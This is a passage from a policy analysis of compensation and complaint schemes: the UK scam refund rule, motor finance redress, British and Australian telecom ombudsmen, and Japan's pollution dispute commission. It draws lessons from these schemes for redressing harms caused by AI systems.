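Frontier, a consultancy that the PSR commissioned, found that the share of all confirmed scam losses refunded rose from 54% to 65%. The PSR also quotes a figure of 97% for claims within the rule's scope. The 65% figure is more useful for judging how well the rule protects scam victims in general, because it includes many losses that the rule doesn't cover.

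Frontier also estimated that scam losses over Faster Payments were £73 million a year lower after the rule began than in 2023, a fall of 21%. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims, leaving a net benefit of £17 million to £29 million. But losses to international scams, which the rule does not cover, rose by £39 million. If the rule pushed all of that fraud abroad, and if scams that victims had not yet reported fell as much as the others, the net result would be between a £4 million loss and an £8 million gain. Frontier thinks the true benefit is higher, because fraudsters' better AI tools would probably have increased losses if the rule had not existed.

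The rule applied to every bank at once, so Frontier had no comparison group. Its best evidence that the rule caused the fall is that the firms with the most to lose improved the most. The five with the highest rates of incoming fraud cut them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%. The incentive should produce this pattern, but firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve somewhat anyway.

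Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports newer, less encouraging figures from the trade body UK Finance, which show that APP losses rose by 22% in the first half of 2026. The figures include payments outside the rule and count each scam when the bank closed the claim. Frontier argued that this delay explained a similar rise in 2025, because many of those claims came from older investment scams. That explanation becomes less plausible the longer the rule has been in force.

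The delay also shows a weakness in the 13-month limit. In 594 investment fraud cases handled by Refundee, a firm that represents victims, people took up to 18 months on average to report the fraud. A deadline that runs from the payment can therefore expire before the victim knows she has a claim. The same could easily happen to people harmed by an algorithm they don't know about. In its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026), the PSR says it will consider the limit as part of a review, with a consultation due in December 2026 and decisions in May 2027.

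### Careless customers and absent platforms

Frontier found no sign that the rule had made customers more careless, although some people had predicted that customers sure of a refund would stop taking care. Banks have refused only about 3% of claims for lack of care, but this is weak evidence because they told Frontier that gross negligence is hard to prove. A better reason to doubt the prediction is that only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the policy existed, and people can't rely on a refund they have never heard of. However, such low awareness also means that the prediction has not yet been properly tested.

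One firm refused more than a quarter of claims because the customer had been careless, while others refused none for that reason. Refund rates ranged from 21% to 94% of losses, partly because firms record scams differently. Even under a rule this detailed, how customers fare depends somewhat on which bank they use.

The complaint about platforms is harder to answer. About 69% of scams by number, and 30% by value, begin on online platforms, and another 31% by value begin with phone calls and texts, but neither platforms nor phone companies pay any part of the refunds. The Paypers' *Payments Association demands shared liability for APP fraud originating on digital platforms* reports on a white paper in which a payments trade body calls for platforms to share liability, verify advertisers' identities and face penalties if they repeatedly fail to prevent scams.

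Banks have an interest in this argument, but it follows from the PSR's own reasoning. If a receiving bank should pay because it can detect a fraudster's account, a platform that can detect a fraudulent advertisement should arguably pay too. A platform's role is harder to prove in practice, because every transfer leaves a record of both banks, while showing where a scam began may depend on the victim's memory or the platform's own logs. The PSR wants "a step-change" from technology and phone companies, and plans to publish data in December 2026 on the platforms that fraudsters use most.

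### The hidden commission on car loans

Many British drivers buy cars on credit that the dealer arranges, and the lender pays the dealer a commission. Under a "discretionary commission arrangement", the dealer could set the customer's interest rate and earned more when it was higher. Customers often did not know this. The FCA banned such arrangements in 2021, but millions of older loans remained.

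On 1 August 2025 the Supreme Court decided three linked cases about car loan commission. Macfarlanes' *Motor finance redress* describes the decision as the peak of several years of changing judgments. The court rejected the broadest argument, that dealers owed their customers a duty of loyalty. If that argument had succeeded, almost any undisclosed commission might have led to a claim. But it found that one borrower, Marcus Johnson, had an unfair relationship with his lender under the Consumer Credit Act 1974. The commission was 55% of the total charge for credit, and nobody had properly told him about it or about the dealer's ties to the lender.

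That ruling decided Johnson's case, but millions of other borrowers still had to argue about how closely their loans resembled his. The FCA therefore set up an industry-wide scheme and published the final rules on 30 March 2026. It covers loans made between April 2007 and November 2024 in which a discretionary arrangement, an especially high commission or a tie that favoured one lender was not adequately disclosed. The scheme is free to use, according to Mayer Brown's *FCA finalises Motor Finance Consumer Redress Scheme* (2026), but excludes people whose complaints the ombudsman has already considered.

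Borrowers whose cases closely resemble Johnson's get the whole commission back. Most others get the average of the commission and an estimate of the extra interest they paid. The estimate assumes that a fair interest rate would have been 17% lower, or 21% lower for loans made before April 2014, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains.

As an invented example, take a £10,000 loan over four years from 2018, at an annual rate of 10%. Lowering the rate by 17% gives 8.3%, which would have saved the borrower about £360. If the dealer's commission was £640, she receives

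(£640 + £360) ÷ 2 = £500,

plus interest, subject to a cap. The interest is the Bank of England's rate plus one percentage point, and never less than 3%, according to CMS's *FCA Motor Finance Redress Scheme*.

Lenders can use the motor finance redress formula to calculate millions of payments from their loan records. They don't have to establish whether a dealer raised a particular borrower's rate, or whether the borrower would have shopped around if she had known. As a result, some borrowers will receive too much and others too little.

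The FCA's *Motor finance redress scheme* (2026) estimates that 12.1 million agreements qualify for compensation. It expects lenders to pay £7.5 billion in compensation and £1.6 billion in other costs. It says that settling the same liabilities without a scheme would cost firms £6 billion more. *Car finance payouts pushed back to 2027* (Ingham, 2026) gives the average payment as £829.

The £7.5 billion estimate is based on 75% of eligible borrowers taking part. The FCA's earlier proposal put compensation at £8.2 billion with 85% taking part. Dividing each sum by its take-up rate gives about £10 billion under the final rules and £9.6 billion under the proposal. So the estimate fell because fewer people are expected to claim, and about £2.5 billion would stay with the lenders. A 75% take-up would still be very high compared with the invented energy overcharge, where individual complaints recovered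 0.5% of the money.

### Why nobody has been paid yet

The 75% figure is still a forecast. Consumer Voice, a campaign group, challenged the scheme for paying too little, and carmakers and lenders also challenged it. *Tribunal extends motor finance challenge hearing to 3 March with redress suspended* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Upper Tribunal will hear the case from 16 February to 3 March 2027. Lenders do not have to pay anything under the scheme until the hearing ends.

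The FCA asked the tribunal to dismiss Consumer Voice's challenge, accusing the group and the law firm Courmacs Legal of a "want of candour" about their commercial motives (Holloway, 2026, *FCA Motor Finance Challenge*). Consumer Voice replies that it works with law firms to recover money that companies owe to consumers. Its motives have little bearing on whether the formula is fair. The tribunal seems to want that question answered, since it delayed the hearings to allow expert evidence and to make the FCA explain its calculations (Law360, *Tribunal Ruling On FCA Car Finance Redress Adds Uncertainty*).

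Setting payments for everyone at once also means one legal challenge can delay them all. Lenders have far more reason to go to a tribunal over a total of £9.1 billion than over a single payment of £829. Scam victims get their money back much faster because the reimbursement rule was in place before they were scammed, and the banks know in advance how to divide the cost.

### Which AI harms a payment rule could cover

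The scam rule and the motor finance scheme each settle the hard question of responsibility with one general rule instead of millions of individual decisions. A bank pays because it sent or received the money, and a lender pays because a loan belongs to a defined class. This approach requires a regulator with the power to impose the rule, firms that the regulator can identify, and records of who was affected. A simple formula for estimating the loss also helps.

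The hypothetical energy overcharge meets these conditions well, because the supplier's bills show what each customer paid. A regulator could order the supplier to refund £40 to each overcharged customer, including those who never noticed.

A regulator could also apply the scam rule's equal split to the software developer. The supplier would refund the £40 and reclaim £20 from the developer, without anyone having to establish whether the supplier's data or the developer's model caused the fault. But the regulator would need power over the developer, which an energy regulator may well lack. An equal split also makes most sense if both companies could have prevented the error, just as both banks in a scam can stop a suspicious payment. A developer that couldn't check how the supplier used its model would probably just raise its prices.

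Schemes like these are less suited to wrongly refused loans and job applications. The firm usually knows whom its system rejected, but some of those people would have been rejected anyway, and the value of a lost job varies widely. The remedy might instead be a new decision or a modest fixed payment, like the set sums some telecom customers receive for late repairs. Discrimination is even harder to redress, because a firm that never recorded its applicants' ethnicity cannot easily identify the people its system treated unfairly.

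Bad advice from a general-purpose chatbot meets few of the conditions. The developer is usually outside financial regulation, and although it may have kept the conversation, it has no record of what the user did next or how much she lost. If someone suffers psychological harm after months of conversations, no formula can estimate the loss, so the case has to be assessed individually. When an anonymous user makes a fake intimate image with a model running on his own computer, there may be no firm to pay compensation.

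## Telecom complaint schemes in Britain and Australia

British phone and broadband customers can take a complaint to an independent scheme, and they receive fixed payments automatically for some faults. Australia has one ombudsman for its whole telecom industry. In both countries, the company that sells a service often depends on another company's equipment, and the customer can't see which of them caused a fault, a difficulty that AI also creates.

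### The two British schemes

The general conditions set by Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, require public phone and internet providers that serve consumers or businesses of up to ten people to join an approved complaint scheme and obey its decisions. Ofcom's *Review of ADR in the telecoms sector* (2025) describes the two approved schemes, the Communications Ombudsman and the Communications and Internet Services Adjudication Scheme (CISAS). Each provider chooses which scheme to join, and its customers must use that one.

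Suppose a woman's broadband drops out every evening, but her provider's automated line test finds no fault. She complains to the provider first. If it hasn't resolved the complaint within six weeks, it must write to tell her about its complaint scheme. It must write sooner if they reach deadlock, meaning she has rejected its answer and it doesn't intend to do anything more. The limit was eight weeks for complaints made before 8 April 2026, according to Ofcom's *Quicker complaints resolution and more money in your pocket* (2026).

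Once a customer applies to the scheme, the provider can offer her a settlement. If she turns it down, the scheme's staff weigh the evidence from both sides and decide. They can order a repair, an apology or a payment. As at the Financial Ombudsman Service, the decision binds the provider only if the customer accepts it. She pays nothing, while providers often pay hundreds of pounds per case whether they win or lose, according to ISPreview's *Ofcom Make it Quicker to Raise UK Broadband and Phone Complaints* (2025).

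The Communications Ombudsman is much larger than CISAS. It accepted 31,477 cases in 2024, 28% more than the year before, according to its *Complaints About Telecom Providers Increase 28% in 2024* (2025). CISAS received 7,580 disputes in the year to June 2025, according to CEDR's *ADR Entity Reporting* (2025).

Lucerna's *Alternative Dispute Resolution (ADR) case review* (2024), an independent study that Ofcom commissioned, lists the main kinds of dispute that the two schemes exclude. The schemes do not consider whether a price or other general commercial decision is fair, or decide whether someone committed fraud or broke data protection law. They also turn away disputes better suited to a regulator or a court.

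These exclusions would rule out many complaints about AI. If a faulty billing system charges a customer more than her contract allows, the scheme can order a refund. But if a pricing algorithm offers her a worse contract than it offers her neighbour, the scheme would probably treat her complaint as one about a commercial decision. A customer who believes that her provider unlawfully fed her personal data into a model would also have to take her complaint elsewhere.

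### Why Ofcom shortened the wait

Ofcom collected complaint records from the six main providers for January 2022 to January 2024. The providers resolved 79% of complaints within a week and 94% within six weeks. BT Group resolved 87% within a week, but Virgin Media O2 resolved only 47%.

About 1.4 million complaints were still open after four weeks. Over the next two weeks, providers dealt with about half of these, either by resolving them or by sending them to a scheme. But they dealt with only 19% of the remaining 700,000 or so by week eight. Ofcom therefore chose a six-week limit. It rejected a four-week limit because many customers would have gone to a scheme, which could take another six to eight weeks, just as their provider was about to solve the problem.

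Some providers objected. Virgin Media O2's *Review of ADR in the telecoms sector* (2025), a response to Ofcom's consultation, argued that about 130,000 customers would wait longer, because they would go to the ombudsman when their providers would have settled their complaints between weeks six and eight. This argument is weak, since the rule lets customers go to the ombudsman after six weeks but doesn't oblige them to, and those who expect their provider to settle soon can wait.

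TalkTalk's *Review of ADR in the telecoms sector* (2025) made a better argument against cutting the wait from eight weeks to six. It said that difficult complaints take longer to resolve, and that some depend on information from Openreach, which runs much of the network that other providers use. Ofcom's figures can't show how much of the delay was the providers' fault. But the case for six weeks doesn't depend on who was at fault, because if four in five customers still waiting at week six will also be waiting at week eight, the extra two weeks rarely help them.

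Comms Council UK, a trade body, accepted six weeks for most complaints but wanted exceptions for technical ones and a year to prepare. In its *Statement* (2025), Ofcom gave providers nine months. It had estimated that the change would cost the six main providers £3.5 million a year, or 11 pence per household if they passed on the full cost. TalkTalk pointed out that this estimate left out the one-off costs of changing procedures and any added cost if a larger share of customers used the schemes.

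A bank waiting for an AI developer to investigate a complaint could make the same argument as TalkTalk. Under the telecom rule, a customer can go to the scheme after six weeks even if Openreach is late, so the provider has to get an answer from Openreach by then or risk paying for a case.

### Few eligible customers use the schemes

Only 13% of the customers whom providers referred to a scheme used it. Ofcom had no evidence of why the rest did not. Some providers may have fixed the problem after the referral, since they can keep working on a complaint. Others did a poor job of telling people about the schemes. Of the customers who used the Communications Ombudsman in 2023, only 60% had heard about it from their provider as the rules require, and the figure was 19% for Virgin Media. Ofcom has since seen improvement at some companies.

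The 13% figure is discouraging because these customers had already noticed a problem, identified the company and complained. In the invented energy example, 1,000 of the 100,000 overcharged customers complained to their supplier. If the supplier had rejected all 1,000 complaints, 13% of those customers had gone to an ombudsman, and the ombudsman had ruled for every one of them, only 130 would have received refunds, totalling £5,200 of the £4 million overcharged.

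Those who do use the schemes are fairly satisfied. Jigsaw's *Understanding the Alternative Dispute Resolution (ADR) Process* (2024) followed 77 applicants through surveys and diaries, and interviewed 20 of them at the end. Most found the process helpful. About half of those who received an early offer took it, some mainly to avoid the effort of a full case.

Some applicants felt that they bore too much of the burden of proof, and that decisions repeated the provider's account without addressing their evidence. The participants were volunteers, the interview sample was deliberately weighted towards difficult cases, and complaints of bias came mostly from people who had lost. But Lucerna's reviewers noticed something similar in the case files, often recording a minor concern where a case handler had sided with the provider on evidence that seemed thin or unclear from the customer's point of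 view.

Case handlers also told Lucerna that customers can find it hard to prove an intermittent fault. The woman whose broadband fails every evening may have only a diary to set against the provider's clean line test. Chatbots can fail intermittently too, giving one customer a wrong answer and the next a right one. Ofcom says both schemes decide cases on the information the two sides submit, so even the Communications Ombudsman seems to do less investigating of its own than Gill and Hirst expected of an ombudsman.

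### Whether the two schemes decide alike

Lucerna reviewed 202 closed cases, 106 from the Communications Ombudsman and 96 from CISAS, and chose some of them because they were likely to be complicated. The table combines Lucerna's results, as Ofcom reported them, with Ofcom's own figures on speed.

| | Communications Ombudsman | CISAS |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions judged fair and reasonable | 86% | 91% |
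| Decisions explained clearly enough | 88% | 95% |
| Average award for distress and inconvenience | £107 | £183 |
| Right of appeal | Yes, for new evidence or a factual error | No |
| Decisions within six weeks, January to March 2026 | 99% | 97% |

The speeds are not quite comparable because, as Ofcom explains, the Communications Ombudsman counts its initial decisions and CISAS counts its final ones. The lack of an appeal at CISAS may not matter much. Lucerna looked at ten appeals to the Communications Ombudsman, and only one changed the result.

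The difference in awards is harder to dismiss, because Lucerna's reviewers thought that some of the Communications Ombudsman's awards were lower than they would have expected. The averages may not represent either scheme's full caseload, since Lucerna picked some cases by the size of the award. Ofcom raised the matter with the scheme and concluded that the differences had no material effect on customers. But an extra £76 is a material sum in a broadband dispute, and because providers choose the scheme, a provider that wanted to save money would have a reason to join the one that paid less.

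The consumer group Which? would prefer a single mandatory ombudsman. Ofcom kept both schemes, CISAS and the Communications Ombudsman, because it found no serious inconsistency between them. The case for one scheme is stronger for AI, because if several companies bought the same faulty model, their customers' complaints would be split between two bodies. Ofcom already finds the schemes' data hard to compare, because CISAS classifies a complaint by what the customer thinks went wrong, while the Communications Ombudsman classifies it by what its caseworker concludes after reading the file.

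### Payments without a claim

Many of the largest British providers have also signed up to automatic compensation, which pays broadband and landline customers for certain failures without a complaint. From 1 April 2026 they pay £10.34 for each day of delayed repair after a loss of service, £32.31 for a missed appointment and £6.46 for each day's delay in starting a new service, according to Ofcom. A customer with five days of delayed repair and one missed appointment receives

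5 × £10.34 + £32.31 = £84.01.

The customer doesn't have to prove a loss or know why the line failed. The payment ignores individual circumstances, so someone who lost a week's work from home gets the same as someone who was on holiday. Because the amounts are small and the failures common, this imprecision is probably better than thousands of separate disputes over the value of an evening's broadband.

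Some AI failures would suit a tariff like this. A bank could pay a set amount for each day that an automated fraud check wrongly froze an account, or for each time it missed a deadline for human review. In both cases the bank eventually learns of its mistake, and its records show how long the mistake lasted. An employer whose software wrongly rejects an applicant rarely learns of the error, so nothing would trigger the payment. Automatic compensation is also voluntary, so a provider that hasn't signed up can wait for its customers to complain.

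### The Australian ombudsman

Australian law requires phone and internet companies to belong to the Telecommunications Industry Ombudsman, which the industry funds. The ombudsman's staff first send a complaint back to the company to try again to settle it. If that fails, they try conciliation, a form of mediation in which the neutral person may suggest terms. The ombudsman can then investigate and make a decision, which binds the company if the customer accepts it. Where complaints point to a systemic issue, the ombudsman can raise it with the company and refer it to a regulator, which has enforcement powers the ombudsman lacks.

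*Still too many struggling with mobile phone services, bills* (Johnson, 2025) reports that the ombudsman received 57,592 complaints in the year to June 2025, up 1.6%. Most people still settle with their company. The Australian Communications and Media Authority (ACMA), the industry's regulator, counted more than 184,000 complaints to telecom companies between January and March 2026, of which 7.2% went on to the ombudsman (ACMA, 2026). That share was 6.1% in 2023–24 and 6.6% in 2024–25, and it fell back to 6.6% between April and June 2026.

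In *More telco customers turning to Ombudsman for complaint resolution* (2025), ACMA member Samantha Yorke said that companies were leaving too much of the "heavy lifting" to the ombudsman. She may be right, but a rising share of complaints going to the ombudsman could also mean that more customers had heard of it.

Companies report to ACMA, Australia's telecom regulator, how many complaints they receive directly from customers, including those that never reach the ombudsman. ACMA ranks 33 companies by complaint rate. In early 2026, Starlink had 2 complaints for every 10,000 services and TPG Internet had 79. This kind of reporting is the more useful idea for AI. A regulator could ask banks or insurers to report complaints about automated decisions in the same way. It might then spot a faulty model from one firm's unusual figures, even if hardly any customers took their complaints further.

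### Complaints after the Optus outage

In September 2025 a failure at Optus, one of Australia's largest phone companies, disrupted calls to triple zero, the emergency number, for almost 14 hours in four states and territories, and hundreds of emergency calls failed. Complaints about losing access to emergency services then surged, according to InDaily Queensland's *Mobile complaints surge over callers being cut off from emergency services* (2026).

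The ombudsman received 14,017 complaints between October and December, 3.6% more than in the previous quarter. ChannelNews' *Mobile And Internet Reliability Complaints Surge In Q2* reports that complaints from people with no working phone or internet service rose by 41.6% to 1,961. That increase of about 580 is enough to account for the whole rise in total complaints.

The outage was only one cause. Phone companies were also following regulations that required them to disconnect handsets that could not reliably reach emergency services. Owners might not have discovered this defect until they needed an ambulance, so they had no reason to complain until the company disconnected them for their own protection. A company that withdrew a dangerous AI system could likewise receive more complaints about the withdrawal than it ever had about the danger, which would mislead anyone judging the system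 by its complaint figures.

Total complaints were almost unchanged in the next quarter, at 14,002, but those seeking compensation for financial loss rose by 32.7%, according to the Wangaratta Chronicle. An ombudsman can handle a shop's claim for sales lost during an outage reasonably well. But a failed emergency call can contribute to a death, and preventing further failures is the regulator's job.

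### The platforms outside the scheme

InDaily Queensland reports that Australians also take complaints about social networks to the telecom ombudsman, which is not equipped to resolve them. According to Gilgandra Weekly's *Are we surprised?* (2026), account access problems were increasing in late 2025. Users can lose an account to a hacker, or to an automated check that wrongly flags them as one. They may lose their photographs, their contacts or the page that brings in their customers, and find nobody at the platform who will review the case. The ombudsman can record what happened, but the platform is not a member of the scheme and has no duty to respond.

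The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission recommended an ombudsman for digital platforms in 2019. It wanted platforms to meet minimum standards for handling complaints themselves, and an outside body to handle disputes they failed to settle. It made a similar recommendation in 2022. In December 2023 the government agreed in principle, but asked the industry to develop voluntary standards for handling complaints internally first. The commission renewed its call for an outside body in June 2025. In February 2026 the telecom ombudsman was still collecting complaints that it could not resolve.

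A law passed in 2025 allows the government to make platforms join an outside complaint scheme, but only for scams, so it doesn't cover users locked out by an automated check. The EU instead lets users appeal against platforms' decisions to certified private bodies.

Platforms make far more decisions than phone companies do, many of them about speech. If an ombudsman charged a platform a case fee of several hundred pounds for each disputed post, the platform could be pushed into restoring any post whose removal a user complained about. This is much less of a problem with lost accounts, where the main question is usually who owns the account. A scheme could therefore start with lost accounts and leave disputes over speech until later.

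### Making AI companies join

A regulator that controls entry to an industry can require firms to join a complaint scheme as a condition of operating. An energy or insurance regulator could use that power over firms that deploy AI, and in many countries those firms already belong to a scheme. AI developers generally need no permission to do business, so a legislature would have to create the duty to join. It would also have to define who counts as a developer, which is difficult because AI products have long supply chains.

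Even a clear duty to join a scheme has to be enforced. Ofcom used a year's complaints to identify 58 providers that apparently should have belonged to a scheme but didn't. CMS's *Accelerated access to ADR and enhanced scheme standards* notes that these include smaller providers, and that Ofcom can fine companies that break its conditions. Ofcom learned of these companies because their customers knew whom they were paying and tried to complain. A small AI developer's customers may never have heard of it, because they deal only with the company that uses its model.

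The telecom schemes also depend on a contract. A British scheme can refuse a case because the person complaining is not the provider's customer. That rule causes little trouble in telecom, where most people with a grievance are customers. But a job applicant rejected by hiring software is not a customer of the employer or the software company. To hear such cases, an AI scheme would have to accept complaints from anyone a system had made a decision about.

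## Japan's pollution dispute commission and proof of cause

The British telecom schemes decide cases on the evidence the two sides submit, so a customer who cannot show why her line keeps failing may lose. Japan's Environmental Dispute Coordination Commission, a public body that settles pollution disputes, looks for the cause itself. It can send experts into a factory at public expense to find out whether the factory made its neighbours ill.

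### Why Japan looked beyond the courts

Industrial pollution caused several epidemics in Japan in the 1950s and 1960s. In Minamata, mercury from a chemical plant paralysed people, killed some of them and deformed their children. *The 1973 Japanese Law for the Compensation of Pollution-Related Health Damage* (Gresser, 1975) explains that companies had traditionally answered such complaints with consolation payments. The payments restored calm, but the companies did not admit responsibility or promise to pollute less. Victims began to sue in 1967. They had to prove the direct scientific cause of their illness, and companies could keep much of the evidence secret.

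Japan's parliament created a separate route for pollution disputes in 1970. According to Okubo, in *Japanese Administrative ADR in Environmental Matters*, disputes were multiplying, and businesses also wanted the state to help settle them quickly. The first commission could only help the parties agree. In 1972 parliament replaced it with the present commission, which is more independent and can also decide disputes.

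The prime minister appoints the commission's seven members with parliament's consent and can dismiss them only on limited grounds. The commission can appoint up to 30 outside experts. It deals with air, water and soil pollution, noise, vibration, subsidence and bad smells. Prefectures, Japan's regional governments, have their own boards or panels for smaller disputes, but only the national commission can adjudicate.

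### The five procedures

| Procedure | What the commission does | Legal force of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | Encourages the parties to settle | A contract, if they agree |
| Conciliation | Leads the negotiations and may propose terms | A contract, if they agree |
| Arbitration | Decides a dispute that both sides have agreed to submit | Binds both sides |
| Adjudication of liability | Decides whether someone owes compensation, and how much | Becomes a contract unless a party sues within 30 days |
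| Adjudication of the cause of damage | Decides whether a particular activity caused the harm | Creates no duty to pay |

Parties rarely use the commission's mediation or arbitration. Okubo counted three mediations and one arbitration between 1970 and 2017, compared with 731 conciliations and 277 adjudications. In conciliation, the commission can propose terms and set a deadline of at least 30 days, and a party that doesn't object by then is legally treated as having accepted them. If one party breaks the agreement, the other has to go to court to enforce it, although the commission can check what has happened and recommend compliance.

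Adjudication of liability resembles a lawsuit. In a case about arsenic poisoning in the city of Kamisu, the commission ordered Ibaraki Prefecture to pay a total of 28.26 million yen, according to the commission's *Environmental Dispute Settlement System*. Residents applied in July 2006 and received the decision in May 2012.

### How the commission decides what caused a harm

In an adjudication of the cause of damage, the commission decides only what caused the harm, not fault or compensation. Suppose a family falls ill soon after a factory opens nearby. Under the *Act on the Settlement of Environmental Pollution Disputes* (1970), either the family or the factory can ask the commission whether the factory caused the illness. If the family has an unavoidable reason for not naming the factory, they can apply without doing so, though the panel may later order them to name it.

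A panel of three or five commissioners holds hearings, normally in public. It can order people to testify or hand over documents, and its staff can enter the factory with an expert. It can also widen the inquiry and bring in a third party, for example if the evidence points to another plant. Someone who fears that evidence will disappear can ask the commission to secure it before she applies.

The penalties for obstruction are small. A company that refuses to produce a document faces a fine of up to 30,000 yen, around $200, which would hardly deter a large manufacturer. A similar body for AI would need heavier penalties.

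The applicant pays a fee, and each side generally pays its own costs, but the state pays for expert investigations. The commission says its conciliation fees are about a quarter of court fees. The company pays no British-style case fee, so taxpayers cover most of the cost even when the company is responsible.

According to the commission's *Outline of Procedures*, a finding on cause "does not define the rights and obligations of the parties". A family that wins still has to negotiate compensation or claim it separately. But the commission must send the finding to the relevant public authorities, and it can recommend measures to stop the pollution from spreading.

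A court can also refer the question of cause to the commission during a lawsuit. In 2004 the Toyama District Court asked the commission whether sand flushed from the Dashidaira Dam had damaged local fishing. After an expert investigation and 14 hearings, the commission answered in March 2007 that the sand had harmed the seaweed harvest, but it did not accept the rest of the alleged damage. In a Fukuoka case that a court referred in 2018, the commission did not accept that noise from a building's outdoor machinery had made a neighbour ill. A judge hearing a case about an AI system could use similar help, since few courts have staff who can test a model.

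### The Suginami case

In 1996 the Tokyo Metropolitan Government opened a station in Suginami, a residential part of the city, to compact non-burnable waste before lorries took it away. Full operation began on 1 April, after nearly two months of trial runs. That July the local council interviewed 864 people living nearby. About 120 said they felt unwell, most often with sore throats, headaches or coughs. In 1997, 18 people asked the commission to decide whether the station was the cause.

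In its Suginami ruling of June 2002, the commission started with when and where people fell ill. The council had recorded 45 people living close to the station whose symptoms began between April and August 1996. After that there were at most five new cases a month, spread over a wider area. The commission held that this pattern created a presumption that chemicals from the station had made the residents ill, unless Tokyo could show otherwise.

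Tokyo replied that tests had found no dangerous concentration of any chemical. But the commission's experts had assessed only measurements taken from 30 July 1996 onwards, so the tests could not rule out harmful emissions in the spring. The station's ventilation system had no charcoal filter until March 1997, and more chemicals had escaped through it than through the filtered exhaust. Until mid-July 1996 the station had also discharged untreated waste water into the public sewer, which had probably released hydrogen sulphide, an irritant gas, through street and household drains. But the gas could not explain all the symptoms, so the commission did not treat it as the only cause.

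The commission also considered other explanations. Traffic fumes had not increased noticeably that spring, and the treated wood in a nearby park, which Tokyo blamed, had arrived well before the outbreak.

A 1999 survey gave the presumption some support. The council sent questionnaires about 11 symptoms to 800 randomly chosen people in each of four districts. For nine of the symptoms, people living nearer the station were clearly more likely to report that the symptom had begun between May 1996 and May 1998. The survey did not allow for differences in smoking or time spent at home, and the commission accepted that the survey alone could not prove the cause.

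Tokyo's best argument was that the station's own workers and people near similar stations were healthy. The commission dismissed this in one sentence because residents near this station had in fact become ill. That answer is rather weak, since the workers spent all day at the source and their good health was some evidence that the station was not to blame.

The commission found for 14 of the 18 applicants. It explained that more than 20 million chemicals exist and that the toxicity of most is unknown, so requiring residents to prove which one had harmed them would be asking the impossible.

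The other four did not fit the pattern. One had red eyes only once, near the exhaust tower. Another had a history of allergic reactions and had felt ill at a railway station 750 metres away. The third lived about a kilometre away and became ill only around September. The fourth had a rash that began on the upper arms, which the commission thought unlikely if the cause was in the air. Under the Act, they could not appeal against the decision. They could still sue Tokyo for damages, but they would have had to prove the cause without a finding in their favour.

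Even the 14 won only in part. Some were still ill after August 1996, but by then new complaints had fallen sharply and Tokyo had stopped discharging the waste water. The commission said the cause of their later illness was unknown.

Nobody received money from the decision itself. The Japan Times reported that the commission told the authorities to take appropriate measures, and that Tokyo promised to examine the ruling but the station stayed open. The station closed in 2009, according to Okubo. Changes to the waste water and the filters probably helped residents most, and these were made years before the ruling.

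Later applicants have found it hard to repeat this success. The commission dismissed claims that two plants processing waste plastic had made residents ill in its Neyagawa ruling, and similar claims about an incinerator in its Noda ruling. In a case from Koto, another part of Tokyo, it accepted that smells from excavated soil had disturbed the neighbours, but not that chemicals in the soil had damaged their health. Okubo argues that some cases remain too difficult even for the commission's experts, and that the law should lighten the burden of proof, as South Korean law does in places by presuming causation.

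### Recent cases and how they end

The commission's annual report for the year to March 2026 records 62 cases, of which 26 were new. About half concerned noise, and about 70% of applicants had no lawyer. The commission closed 25 adjudications.

| Outcome | Liability | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Settled through conciliation | 6 | 4 |
| Decided largely for the applicant | 1 | 0 |
| Dismissed on the merits | 5 | 2 |
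| Turned away without a decision on the merits | 3 | 4 |

No applicant won a finding on cause that year, although the four who settled may have obtained something they wanted. The one successful liability claim concerned a person who had worked near a building materials factory and died of mesothelioma, a cancer linked to asbestos. The commission accepted that dust from the factory caused the cancer and granted most of the heirs' claim for 33 million yen.

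The commission aims to finish an adjudication within 15 months, or two years if it needs a specialist investigation. The four cause cases that settled took between 17 and 27 months. This is slow compared with a British ombudsman, but the disputes are harder. Local authorities deal with most pollution problems before they reach the commission. They received 66,931 complaints in the year to March 2025. Of the complaints they resolved about the main kinds of pollution, nearly two thirds took a week or less.

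Proof of cause is not always enough to win compensation. In 2022, a group of 153 people with asthma and similar diseases claimed compensation from the state and seven carmakers over diesel fumes. The commission rejected the claim in May 2025 because making and selling the cars was not a deliberate or negligent wrong, and the state had not acted unlawfully by failing to regulate them more strictly. People harmed by AI could have the same difficulty winning compensation from a developer that showed it had taken reasonable care.

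Critics often say that mediated settlements preserve the status quo. Residents of Nishinomiya had sought 3.76 million yen over noise, vibration and fumes from major roads. They settled in March 2026 on terms that included a promise from the state and the road company to keep working on noise reduction. The prefectural boards' results are similar. Okubo reports that 16 of the 43 cases they closed in 2017 ended in agreement, usually on some change to how the site operated, but only two involved closing or moving it.

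But some settlements have had large effects. On the island of Teshima, companies had illegally dumped about 500,000 tonnes of industrial waste. The commission spent 236 million yen, over $2 million, on surveying the pollution, and in 2000 the prefecture agreed to have all the waste removed and treated. In an earlier dispute, Japanese manufacturers agreed to stop making studded tyres, which were filling the air with road dust, and parliament then passed a law that covered imported tyres as well. Both disputes involved visible pollution and many people. Someone complaining alone about an algorithm would have much less bargaining power.

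### Compensation without individual proof

In 1973 Japan's parliament arranged to pay pollution victims without examining the cause of each illness. By then victims were winning lawsuits. In a case about itai-itai disease, a painful bone disease linked to cadmium from a mine, the court accepted statistical evidence of cause. The illness had followed the pollution, was more common where exposure was greater and was rare where exposure was low, and clinical evidence did not contradict the link. Gresser argues that businesses then accepted a compensation scheme because they feared endless litigation.

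The 1973 law covered listed diseases in designated areas. A council of doctors, lawyers and other experts certified each patient, who could then claim medical expenses and lost earnings. A person with asthma in a polluted industrial city did not have to show whose emissions had caused it. The money for air pollution victims came mainly from companies, through a levy that rose with their emissions, and partly from a tax on vehicles by weight. Where a disease came from one known substance, such as mercury, the polluters paid the victims more directly. Victims could still go to court.

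Whom a scheme like this helps depends on where the government draws its boundaries and how long it accepts new claims. Osaka Prefecture's environmental health data show no new certifications there since March 1988, after parliament amended the law. People who developed asthma after that had to prove their own cases, as the 153 applicants in the diesel dispute tried to do.

A levy could suit some AI harms where nobody can identify the developer. The woman who sent £10,000 to a fraudster using her son's cloned voice would probably never learn which company's model produced it. A levy on all developers of voice-cloning software could contribute to her refund. But setting each company's share would be harder than for pollution, because a regulator can measure a chimney's emissions more easily than it can count how often fraudsters use a particular model.

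### What the commission's method could prove about AI

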